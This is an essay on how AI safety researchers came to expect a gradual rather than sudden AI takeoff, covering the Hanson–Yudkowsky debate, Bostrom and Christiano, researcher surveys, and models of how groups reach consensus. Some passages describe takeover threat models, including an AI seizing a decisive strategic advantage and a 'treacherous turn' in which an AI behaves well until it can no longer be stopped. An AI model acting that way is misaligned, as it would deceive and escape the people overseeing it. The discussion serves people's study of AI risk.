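# Why AI safety came to expect a slow takeoff: argument, evidence and social pressure

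## What takeoff speed means and how the debate began

In discussions of artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing catastrophes, have argued since at least 2008 about how long this period would last and what the world would look like during it. For years the best-known scenario was that a single AI system would improve itself, get better at improving itself, and surpass every human institution within days or months. Between about 2016 and 2022, many people in the field came to expect gradual progress across many companies and countries instead. They disagree about why this happened. Some credit better arguments and new evidence, while others point to new recruits, funders, jobs at AI laboratories, trust in respected colleagues and the wish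 to be taken seriously.

Much of the argument involved six organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley called the Singularity Institute until 2013, employed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff would be sudden. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied very large risks to humanity until it closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in the period, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, build some of the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, also builds such systems.

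### Four questions under one name

"Takeoff speed" covers at least four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Continuity means that progress runs without large jumps above its earlier trend. Speed is the calendar time between human-level AI and something far beyond it. Concentration is about whether one project pulls far ahead of everyone else, as in a local takeoff. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the economist Robin Hanson's description of the typical local takeoff scenario, which Hanson rejects. In it, a small team with a single AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in software architecture and races ahead. Timelines are estimates of when very powerful AI arrives. Someone can expect it within five years and still expect a slow takeoff, or expect it in eighty years and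 think the takeoff will last only hours.

Older writing seldom separated speed, abruptness and locality. The *AI Takeoff* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, defined a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, so readers who doubted only the abruptness had no term for their view.

Continuity and calendar speed are the easiest pair to confuse. Suppose a measure of AI capability stands at 1 today, its first doubling takes four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After *t* years the level is 8/(8 − *t*).

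| Year | Level | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 4 years |
| 6 | 4 | 2 years |
| 7 | 8 | 1 year |
| 7.5 | 16 | 6 months |
| 7.75 | 32 | 3 months |

The same rule holds throughout, so this progress is continuous. It is also very fast. The level takes six years to climb from 1 to 4, then less than two more to reach 32. (The formula reaches infinity in year 8, so any real curve would have to depart from it before then.) A discontinuous version might follow the same curve up to year 6 and then jump overnight from 4 to 32. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that tries to distinguish speed from discontinuity, also counts a sudden change in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, even if the level does not jump.

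### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) traces the disputed idea to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who suggested that a smart machine could make itself smarter, then use the gain to make itself smarter still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias with Hanson, who taught at George Mason University and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean an AI improving its own abilities very rapidly.

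Yudkowsky gave the core of his case in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), starting with an analogy to bonds. If a bond's owner spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially, *y* = e^(*mt*). Human engineers have so far improved computers while their own brains stayed much the same. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms also improves its ability to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky expected this feedback either to peter out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or to run away. A gentle course between those outcomes would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this narrow target the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it.

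He had other reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. By his figure, chimpanzees and humans share 95 per cent of their DNA, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. He thought this "lightly" suggested that general intelligence has a threshold. An AI might also gain computing power suddenly. He imagined one improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years, and then taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times faster, all its later improvements would run on the larger base, much as adding uranium to a pile can tip it from subcritical to supercritical. He thought the real break would come once an AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks.

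Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this because he doubted that mathematics could predict the path of a hard takeoff. One reader, Phil, objected that a person who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot rule out a takeoff of six months either. Yudkowsky answered that he was claiming only that the AI would miss the narrow band of speeds at which humans can follow events, since most possible speeds lie outside it. Another reader pointed out that *m* in the equation can take any value, so the equation does not pick out a narrow band or separate fast from slow until somebody estimates *m*. That objection seems right. The mathematics shows why growth might compound, but the claim that it would be too fast for people to follow rests on a judgement about the returns to design effort, which nobody had measured by 2008.

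Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10 per cent. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team invented the mouse, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson reckoned that for one AI to go from unimportance to world domination in about a week, its capability would have to double some sixty times, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would accept. He thought that emulations, working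 computer copies of human brains, would probably come first. But his extrapolation from the farming and industrial revolutions pointed to a transition of a few years at most, followed by a world economy that doubles every week to month. He therefore expected extremely fast change, but denied that one small project would achieve it alone.

Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff longer than a week. He accepted that an AI might take some years to reach its critical point, and he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Both men could accept a takeoff of a couple of years, but they disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project. Saying that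 the field later moved "from fast to slow" therefore leaves unclear which of the four questions it changed its mind about.

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute also hedged a little, writing in 2011 that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff looked comparatively small, "although non-negligible".

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took these ideas to a much larger audience and gave them a more careful form. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on takeoff, lists his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's model is a single fraction:

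rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first humans supply the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as the system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster, and if it rises steeply enough, the takeoff takes decades. The formula allows all three of his categories, and which one occurs depends on recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to estimate.

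Bostrom expected the step from human-level machines to superintelligence to take much less time than reaching human level, but he was more guarded about the most dramatic possibility. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes his suggestion that if one missing insight holds up human-level AI for a long time, the eventual breakthrough "might leapfrog" from below human ability to far above it. Despite his hedge, the critique calls the premise grossly implausible, given how steadily AI had been progressing. The book also contains a much-copied diagram of intelligence against time, which the reading group took as an example rather than a prediction. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reads the diagram as showing a line that turns sharply upward at the human level and again at the crossover, with little acceleration beforehand. The essay draws a smooth alternative beside it that is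 about as steep at the top but begins to accelerate earlier, because AI systems that are mediocre at AI research already speed the research up somewhat. The smooth line therefore reaches human level sooner.

### Christiano's test

Later discussion mostly used a definition from Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful technology before they build the real thing. He defined the resulting slow takeoff in terms of world output, which outsiders could check. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems have already transformed society by the time very powerful ones exist, while in a fast takeoff the world looks much as it did before until very powerful AI arrives.

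World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing by a little under 3 per cent a year. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year. The fastest past doubling listed in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* took 15 years and ended in 1975. A slow takeoff therefore begins with growth nearly four times as fast as the fastest on that list, and a one-year doubling may follow soon after. If the invented curve above represents world output, it easily passes the test for a slow takeoff, because its four-year doubling ends in year 4 and its first one-year doubling runs from year 6 to year 7. Nine months later output has quadrupled again, a pace that most people living through it would not call slow.

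Christiano's slow takeoff would mostly count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. It is called slow because it is slower than the takeoff Yudkowsky described. Christiano was also less sure of it than his reputation suggests. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

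The test has a weakness: it measures the economy, and AI might progress smoothly without affecting output much until late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point, and a reply to the post gives a numerical example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then comes as AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to equal human output, which together with ordinary human growth just about doubled the total. This takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though AI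 output grew at a constant rate throughout. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using world output to measure either one, partly because humanity could lose control of events before growth figures changed at all.

### Why the answer matters

Takeoff speed affects how much warning and practice people get. Alexander's essay explains that in a slow takeoff, researchers can test safety methods on AI systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments can see what is coming. In a fast one, researchers must have the methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, though whoever builds the first system also has far more control over what follows. Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, made a similar point on the podcast AXRP. She said in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) that people may need to prepare before a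 fast intelligence explosion for anything they want to happen after it. People disagree about how much time is enough. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's later judgement that a transition of roughly a decade would leave plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal an AI whose aims differ from its makers'. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is much less optimistic about institutions, warning that they may have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than their procedures allow.

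## How widely slow takeoff was accepted, and when

Published work shows that the arguments changed, but it is harder to show how many people changed their minds. The evidence for that is mostly personal recollection, plus some surveys of safety researchers that dealt mainly with other questions.

### How the arguments changed

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) compared Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* with the arguments others were making five years later. Bostrom thought the danger came from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's capabilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, was likely.

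Adamczewski pointed out that much of this depends on the jump. Bostrom thought one AI system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. To do that, it would have to be far stronger than every other existing AI system. He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once they can no longer stop it. If capabilities grew gradually, people would presumably see weaker systems attempt deception and fail.

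Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that, even in a slow takeoff, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future if companies deploy advanced AI throughout the economy before anyone has solved alignment. They seemed undecided about whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. One reader of Adamczewski's piece observed that Bostrom's scenario requires one AI to be far ahead of the next most capable one, while Christiano and Grace's argument requires only that AI systems in general be far ahead of humans. The same reader doubted the obvious objection that people could fix misalignment while the systems were still weak, because a fault can be easy to see but hard to fix, and a slightly misaligned system may be useful enough that people keep running it.

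Other writers had moved away from alignment altogether. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. None of these arguments depends on a sudden jump, and few of the harms would be existential. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments had generally been discussed in less detail than the old ones.

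This is good evidence of what people were writing, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Adamczewski himself said it was often unclear which argument motivated whom. Another reader had the impression that many people who worked on AI because of the sudden-jump argument had always thought a jump less than 50 per cent likely, but worth preparing for because the stakes were so high. Such a person could write about sudden takeoff in 2014 and gradual takeoff in 2019 without changing their estimate of how likely each was. A third commenter added that there must have been people in 2010 whose main worry was misuse, and that perhaps they had since been let into the field.

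The old and new arguments also do not divide neatly by whether they assume sudden growth. The same commenter noted that one early concern, whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its values, is unrelated to sudden growth. Arms races are a more recent concern, but they make the most sense if the participants expect a sudden gain for whoever moves first.

### What people in the field remembered

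Many AI safety workers belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He recalled that a few years earlier the movement's members most concerned with the long-term future had treated AI risk as by far the most urgent problem. They thought very powerful AI would probably come soon, and probably suddenly. Some wondered whether to encourage people to take doctorates in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. Garfinkel was "pretty confident" that average views had since shifted, and that belief in discontinuous progress and very short timelines had fallen over the previous three years. But he warned that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative.

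Garfinkel said that when he raised problems with the classic arguments in conversation with safety researchers, he met relatively little disagreement. He thought the classic picture of AI risk had become more prominent outside the core safety community than inside it. He cautioned that the researchers he knew were not a random sample.

Max Daniel replied in the same thread that most of this did not match his experience. When he began talking to researchers in mid-2016, he remembered the main positions of 2020 already being there, including MIRI's and Christiano's, and none struck him as particularly prominent. By the summer of 2017 he often heard people, including staff at key organisations, say that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". He did not recall sudden takeoff being an especially common view at an AI strategy event around the end of that year. Most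 people he could think of who had held a considered opinion in 2017 still held roughly the same one. He attributed the change in average views mainly to younger newcomers with machine-learning backgrounds, though he partly withdrew that claim when challenged.

The challenge came from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He had heard people ask whether there was still time to finish a doctorate, and he suggested that the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe might have differed on this.

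Garfinkel's and Daniel's accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Garfinkel was describing the average view in a growing movement, which can change even if no existing member changes their mind. Daniel was describing individuals, mostly ones he knew. But they do disagree about the date. Garfinkel placed the fall between about 2017 and 2020, whereas Daniel thought any large and consistent change must have happened earlier, or else among people he rarely met. If Daniel is right about the summer of 2017, insiders were speaking of the old model in the past tense about half a year before Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in February 2018.

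Daniel's recollection that no view was dominant in 2016 is hard to reconcile with people announcing in 2017 that a model had been replaced. They would hardly have said so unless they thought the model had once been standard. Perhaps they were comparing 2017 with 2014, when *Superintelligence* came out. In that case, the sudden-takeoff view stopped being dominant among insiders early, and the wider movement took longer to notice. This reading fits both men's recollections, but neither of them proposed it.

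Daniel also offered evidence against his own position, a passage in which Hanson described a change since his debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote that the people he now read and talked to mostly worried about failures to control particular AI systems in a competitive world full of them. Many safety researchers would say that Hanson had misunderstood their current concerns. Daniel answered that noticing a change is easier than describing its result correctly, which seems fair. Hanson's remark supports the claim that opinion changed, but it doesn't show when, or whether the same people were involved.

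### What the surveys asked

Two surveys reached safety researchers around the time when agreement on slow takeoff was supposedly widest. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) questioned independent researchers and staff at about a dozen organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) approached people at those three organisations and at OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety experts, covered their general expectations about AI.

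| Source | When people answered | Who answered | Was takeoff a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | Only within one catastrophe scenario |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | No |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 interviewees | Not on the standard list, though some discussed it |

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked two questions about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answers were 20 and 30 per cent respectively, and individual answers ranged from about 2 to 98 per cent. These answers don't show what respondents thought about takeoff,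 since a person can expect a slow takeoff and still think that it will end badly.

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to a drastic, permanent loss from unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 respondents in roughly that group, or 58 per cent, gave more than 10 per cent in answer to his similar first question. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also cast some doubt on his original guess. Any decline in alarm could have come from falling belief in sudden takeoff, or simply from growing hope that the problem would be solved.

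Clarke and colleagues asked a more relevant question. They had respondents suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios, or something else, was to have been the cause. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". The middle half of respondents gave this scenario between 5 and 20 per cent, and at least one gave it 70 per cent or more. The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so this one did not stand out, although it had received far more attention than the others.

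These figures don't directly measure beliefs about takeoff. Suppose someone thinks such a takeoff would double the chance of catastrophe. If they attribute 10 per cent of all catastrophes to the scenario, they must think the takeoff itself only about 5 per cent likely. But the scenario combines speed with a single dominant system and hostile goals. A fast takeoff that involved several AI systems, or that set off a war between countries, would fall under another heading. A low answer therefore shows doubt about Bostrom's best-known scenario, but not necessarily about fast takeoff in general.

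The most useful result is that 69 per cent of those who responded said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these people may only have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first, without becoming more doubtful about fast takeoff. Respondents were also reporting their past opinions from memory. Still, the figure is evidence against the idea that hardly anyone changed their mind, unless most of the revisions were small or made before 2017.

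The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place after the release of GPT-4, so they don't show what people thought in 2020. Four of the 17 interviewees considered a "hard takeoff" likely, to varying degrees, and one considered it unlikely. The interviewer used the term to mean a leap to superintelligence within months, days or even hours once AI can largely automate AI research. The topic did not come up in every conversation, so the other twelve did not necessarily disagree. None of the four worked at MIRI, because nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. David Krueger, one of the interviewees, found it highly plausible that the world could go from business as usual to superhuman AI running out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years.

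### What there was agreement about

Researchers who called their view slow takeoff often meant that progress would be gradual, which need not take long. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported on conversations with Christiano, Shah, Hanson and two others. She and her colleagues chose them because they were relatively optimistic about AI safety, so the interviews don't show how common a view was. In Bergal's notes, Shah stressed that slow takeoff is "not necessarily slow in calendar time" and that "gradual" would describe it better. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* likewise defends the gradual view in terms of continuity. In that sense, even Cotra's couple of years could count as gradual.

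There was also considerable doubt alongside the agreement. Christiano himself had not ruled out a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky never accepted the gradual view. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* opens by noting a lack of consensus. After Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the matter again in late 2021, *Continuity Assumptions* still described continuity as a basic disagreement that would be hard to resolve.

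Slow takeoff was therefore a consensus only in a loose sense. By about 2020, most safety researchers outside MIRI had probably stopped treating a sudden leap by one AI system as the default. The testimony suggests this, and the 2020 survey is consistent with it. There is much less evidence that they agreed on a takeoff lasting many years, or that they had ruled out a fast one. For 2017, there is little evidence beyond Daniel's memory of what insiders were saying. In 2025, Steven Byrnes estimated that over 95 per cent of the field sees a smooth path from language models to superintelligence, but this was one researcher's impression.

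Because the date of the change is uncertain, so is the role of Christiano's 2018 essay. If the change took place mainly between 2017 and 2020, the essay could have caused much of it. If insiders had already dropped the older model by the summer of 2017, the essay can at most have spread and strengthened a view they had reached some other way, perhaps through private conversations and unpublished drafts.

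## How to tell a consensus built on evidence from a fashion

Twenty researchers may share a view because each weighed the evidence, or because a few did and the rest followed. The two groups look much the same from the outside. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have studied how groups come to agree, and their work suggests ways to tell the two apart. But they mostly had doctors, consumers or laboratory scientists in mind, so their models need care when applied to a small field that depends on a few funders.

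### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people copy those who came before them and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can form even when everybody reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, explain the idea with balls in an urn. The urn holds five balls, and it is equally likely that three are blue and two yellow or the other way round. People take turns drawing a ball, putting it back and announcing which colour they think is in the majority. Each person hears all the earlier guesses but sees only their own ball, which has the majority colour 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly split goes with the colour of their own ball.

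Here is one possible run with an urn that is mostly blue.

| Person | Ball drawn | Earlier guesses | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow | none | yellow |
| 2 | yellow | 1 yellow | yellow |
| 3 | blue | 2 yellow | yellow |
| 4 | blue | 3 yellow | yellow |
| 5 | blue | 4 yellow | yellow |

The third person knows of two yellow balls and one blue, so yellow is the sensible guess. The third person would have said yellow after drawing either color, so the fourth learns nothing from that guess and faces the same choice. All five people say yellow even though three of them drew blue, and everyone after them will say yellow too.

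The first two balls both point to the right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and to the wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the other 48 per cent of cases the two guesses cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16) of cases, or about 31 per cent. The chance that a cascade has started by the tenth guess is more than 97 per cent.

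The exact error rate depends on the details of the model. The Noisy Channel's *An Information Cascade* (2010) gives one in five when each ball is right two-thirds of the time. In the original 1992 model, people with tied evidence toss a coin, which raises the error rate in the 60 per cent case to about 37 per cent.

An outsider who hears twenty people in a row say "yellow" can count only the first two as evidence, because the other eighteen would have said yellow whatever colour they drew. Each ball multiplies the odds in favour of its colour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. An outsider who treated all twenty answers as independent would put them at 1.5²⁰, about 3,300 to 1.

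Copying helps a little, since a person who relied only on the ball they drew would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. But the group wastes most of what its members know. If a hundred people each revealed which ball they had drawn and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

A respected leader can make things worse. Suppose the first person's ball is right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else's 60 per cent. The second person does best to copy the first, and so does everybody after that. The whole group then relies on one ball and is wrong 39 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention an old remedy in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow the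 senior ones. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues expected a scientific theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters, because even physicists can check the evidence for only a few major theories and must take the rest on trust.

The model leaves out much of what researchers do. The people in it choose once, between two options, in a fixed order, and give no reasons. When people can also see the evidence behind earlier choices, the group eventually gets the right answer. AI safety researchers published long arguments, replied to one another and often stated probabilities, so a pure cascade among them is unlikely. The model fits better for people who heard what respected colleagues had concluded but never went through the reasons. It does, however, understate one problem in a small field. It assumes that everyone draws a ball independently, but members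 of a small field read the same few essays, so even if all twenty think for themselves, they may be relying on the evidence of the same two balls.

Stating probabilities helps less when the evidence is weak. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who must pick a number between 0 and 1 from an evenly spaced list, and who lose more the further their pick is from the truth. If each private signal is right 70 per cent of the time, lengthening the list from three numbers to five cuts the group's typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2. If signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, even going from three numbers to forty-nine does not help, because everyone still settles on or near the middle. A moderate view can therefore win general agreement simply because it is the safe choice for people who know little.

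People who say what they think can help a group recover from a wrong cascade. Peres and colleagues added people to the model who always announce their own ball, whatever the others have said, and proved that later guesses become almost perfectly accurate if there are enough of them. The proportion needed can shrink as the group grows. They cite laboratory experiments in which many participants did behave this way. Their result concerns very large groups, so it is only a rough guide to small ones. But with balls that are right 60 per cent of the time, their formula has roughly the first hundred people all announcing their own ball, which suggests that a field of a hundred people should have very little copying.

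### Settling too early with the evidence in view

Scientists can settle on the wrong method even when they share their evidence and not just their conclusions. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) shows this with computer simulations in which scientists try to find out which of two methods works better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks more promising, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the newer method is better but its first few trials go badly, and everyone hears about those trials, everyone drops it and nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. If scientists share results with fewer colleagues, some never hear about the bad trials and keep testing the method.

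In some conditions, then, a community is more reliable, but slower to reach a conclusion, when its members know less about one another's results. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication, because scientists who start with extreme beliefs keep testing a method after others have given up. A community with both stubborn members and poor communication may never agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more generally that many ways of improving a team's answers work by keeping several possible solutions under consideration for a while.

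These results don't show that close contact is generally harmful. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran this kind of model with different settings and found that the advantage of having fewer connections was not robust. There is also some evidence from an experiment with people, which Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*. Groups searched for good solutions to a problem. Those who saw one another's answers throughout explored too little, though everybody benefited when someone found a good answer. Those who saw the others' answers only every third round did better, because they explored on their own and still copied what worked.

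Zollman's model fits the choice of a research method better than it fits a forecast, because his scientists can repeat their trials and nobody can repeat an AI takeoff to see how often it is slow. It is also harder to tell who influences whom in a field that depends on one main funder, since two groups that never speak may still influence each other if both pay close attention to what the funder thinks.

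The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked why a field might want some of its members to work on the less likely theory. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the passage that *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until Lavoisier's experiment at noon on 23 April reverses the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would change sides as soon as the news arrived.

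A field can lower its chance of a discovery by having every researcher work on the theory most likely to be right. Suppose exactly one of two theories is right, and each of twenty researchers has an independent 20 per cent chance of making the decisive discovery if they work on the right one. If all twenty work on a theory with a 51 per cent chance of being right, the field makes the discovery about 50 per cent of the time. If ten work on each, it succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. Even when the field is 90 per cent confident in one theory, moving five of the twenty to the other raises the chance of success from 89 to 94 per cent.

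Holding out can therefore be rational from the field's point of view, even if the holdouts are probably wrong. They don't need selfless motives either. University of Washington's *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, sums up Kitcher's view that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science than those who care only about truth. Scientists who want credit have a reason to join the less crowded side, since they will get a larger share of it if that side succeeds.

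This mechanism works only if someone pays the minority in the meantime. In a large discipline, many universities and grant-makers may do this without any plan. In a small field, one funder's judgement can determine how many people work on each idea. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues more generally that the division of scientific effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. Kitcher's argument also gives people a reason besides high stakes to work on a scenario they think unlikely, which is that too few others may be looking at it.

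### When agreement indicates knowledge

These models show how groups can go wrong, but an outsider needs to know when to trust an existing agreement. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions: the people who agree share standards of evidence and basic concepts, several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree.

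Miller's conditions are meant to exclude three other explanations of agreement. One is luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Another is a shared bias, or misleading evidence, that the group has little chance of correcting on its own. The third is what he calls non-cognitive consensus, in which people agree for reasons unrelated to whether the view is true. His example is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists disagreed seriously about safe doses but presented a united front, because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with scientific uncertainty.

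The geneticists agreed in one sense, because they had accepted a common position. Miller treats scientific consensus in general as joint acceptance, which doesn't require every member to believe the view privately. This makes it harder to find out what a field believed, since public statements show what people were willing to defend as members of the group, and their private probabilities may have been quite different.

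Tucker (2003) is stricter, arguing in *The epistemic significance of consensus* that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for presuming that people know something. According to Miller, Tucker also thinks that any dissent rules out a consensus. Miller disagrees, because there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few scientists dispute it.

The size of the group that agrees also matters. A book quoted by the blog Vridar (2025) argues that agreement is usually meaningful when it spans hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions. If only a handful of experts are competent or interested enough to have a view, they may well be right, but an outsider has to follow their reasoning rather than rely on their agreement.

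AI safety around 2020 fell somewhere in between, and probably nearer the handful. Its members did not fully share standards of evidence either. Hanson relied on the history of economic growth, while Yudkowsky relied on how feedback works inside a single machine. Many also shared a funder, an online forum and a few cities. On Miller's account, their agreement about takeoff was therefore weak evidence by itself, though that doesn't count against the arguments behind it.

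### How scientific fields have changed

Scientific fields sometimes change because different people enter them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined what happened in areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. An earlier version covers 452 such researchers. The date of an early death usually has little to do with the state of ideas in a subfield, so if the people publishing there change soon afterwards, the researcher's absence is a plausible cause.

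The dead scientist's collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published more, by 8.6 per cent on average in the earlier version. The extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, drew on different earlier research, and often came from scientists who had not worked in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had seemed reluctant to challenge the field's leader while that person was alive.

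The study measures who published and how often others cited them, not what they believed, so it doesn't show whether the surviving members changed their minds. It also looks at established fields in which the leaders' departure let others in. AI safety was growing fast, so newcomers could outnumber the early members without any of them leaving, and Yudkowsky himself was still arguing for sudden takeoff. The more general lesson is that a field's opinions can change a good deal through changes in who takes part, and that the newcomers' work may be better than what it replaces.

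Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied a change that happened while the leaders were still in place. She used interviews and other qualitative methods to find out why so many laboratories took up research on oncogenes, genes involved in turning normal cells cancerous. She concluded that the theory spread because it came with standard techniques for manipulating DNA, which let scientists from different specialities start experiments in their own laboratories. Each laboratory that adopted the approach made it more useful to others.

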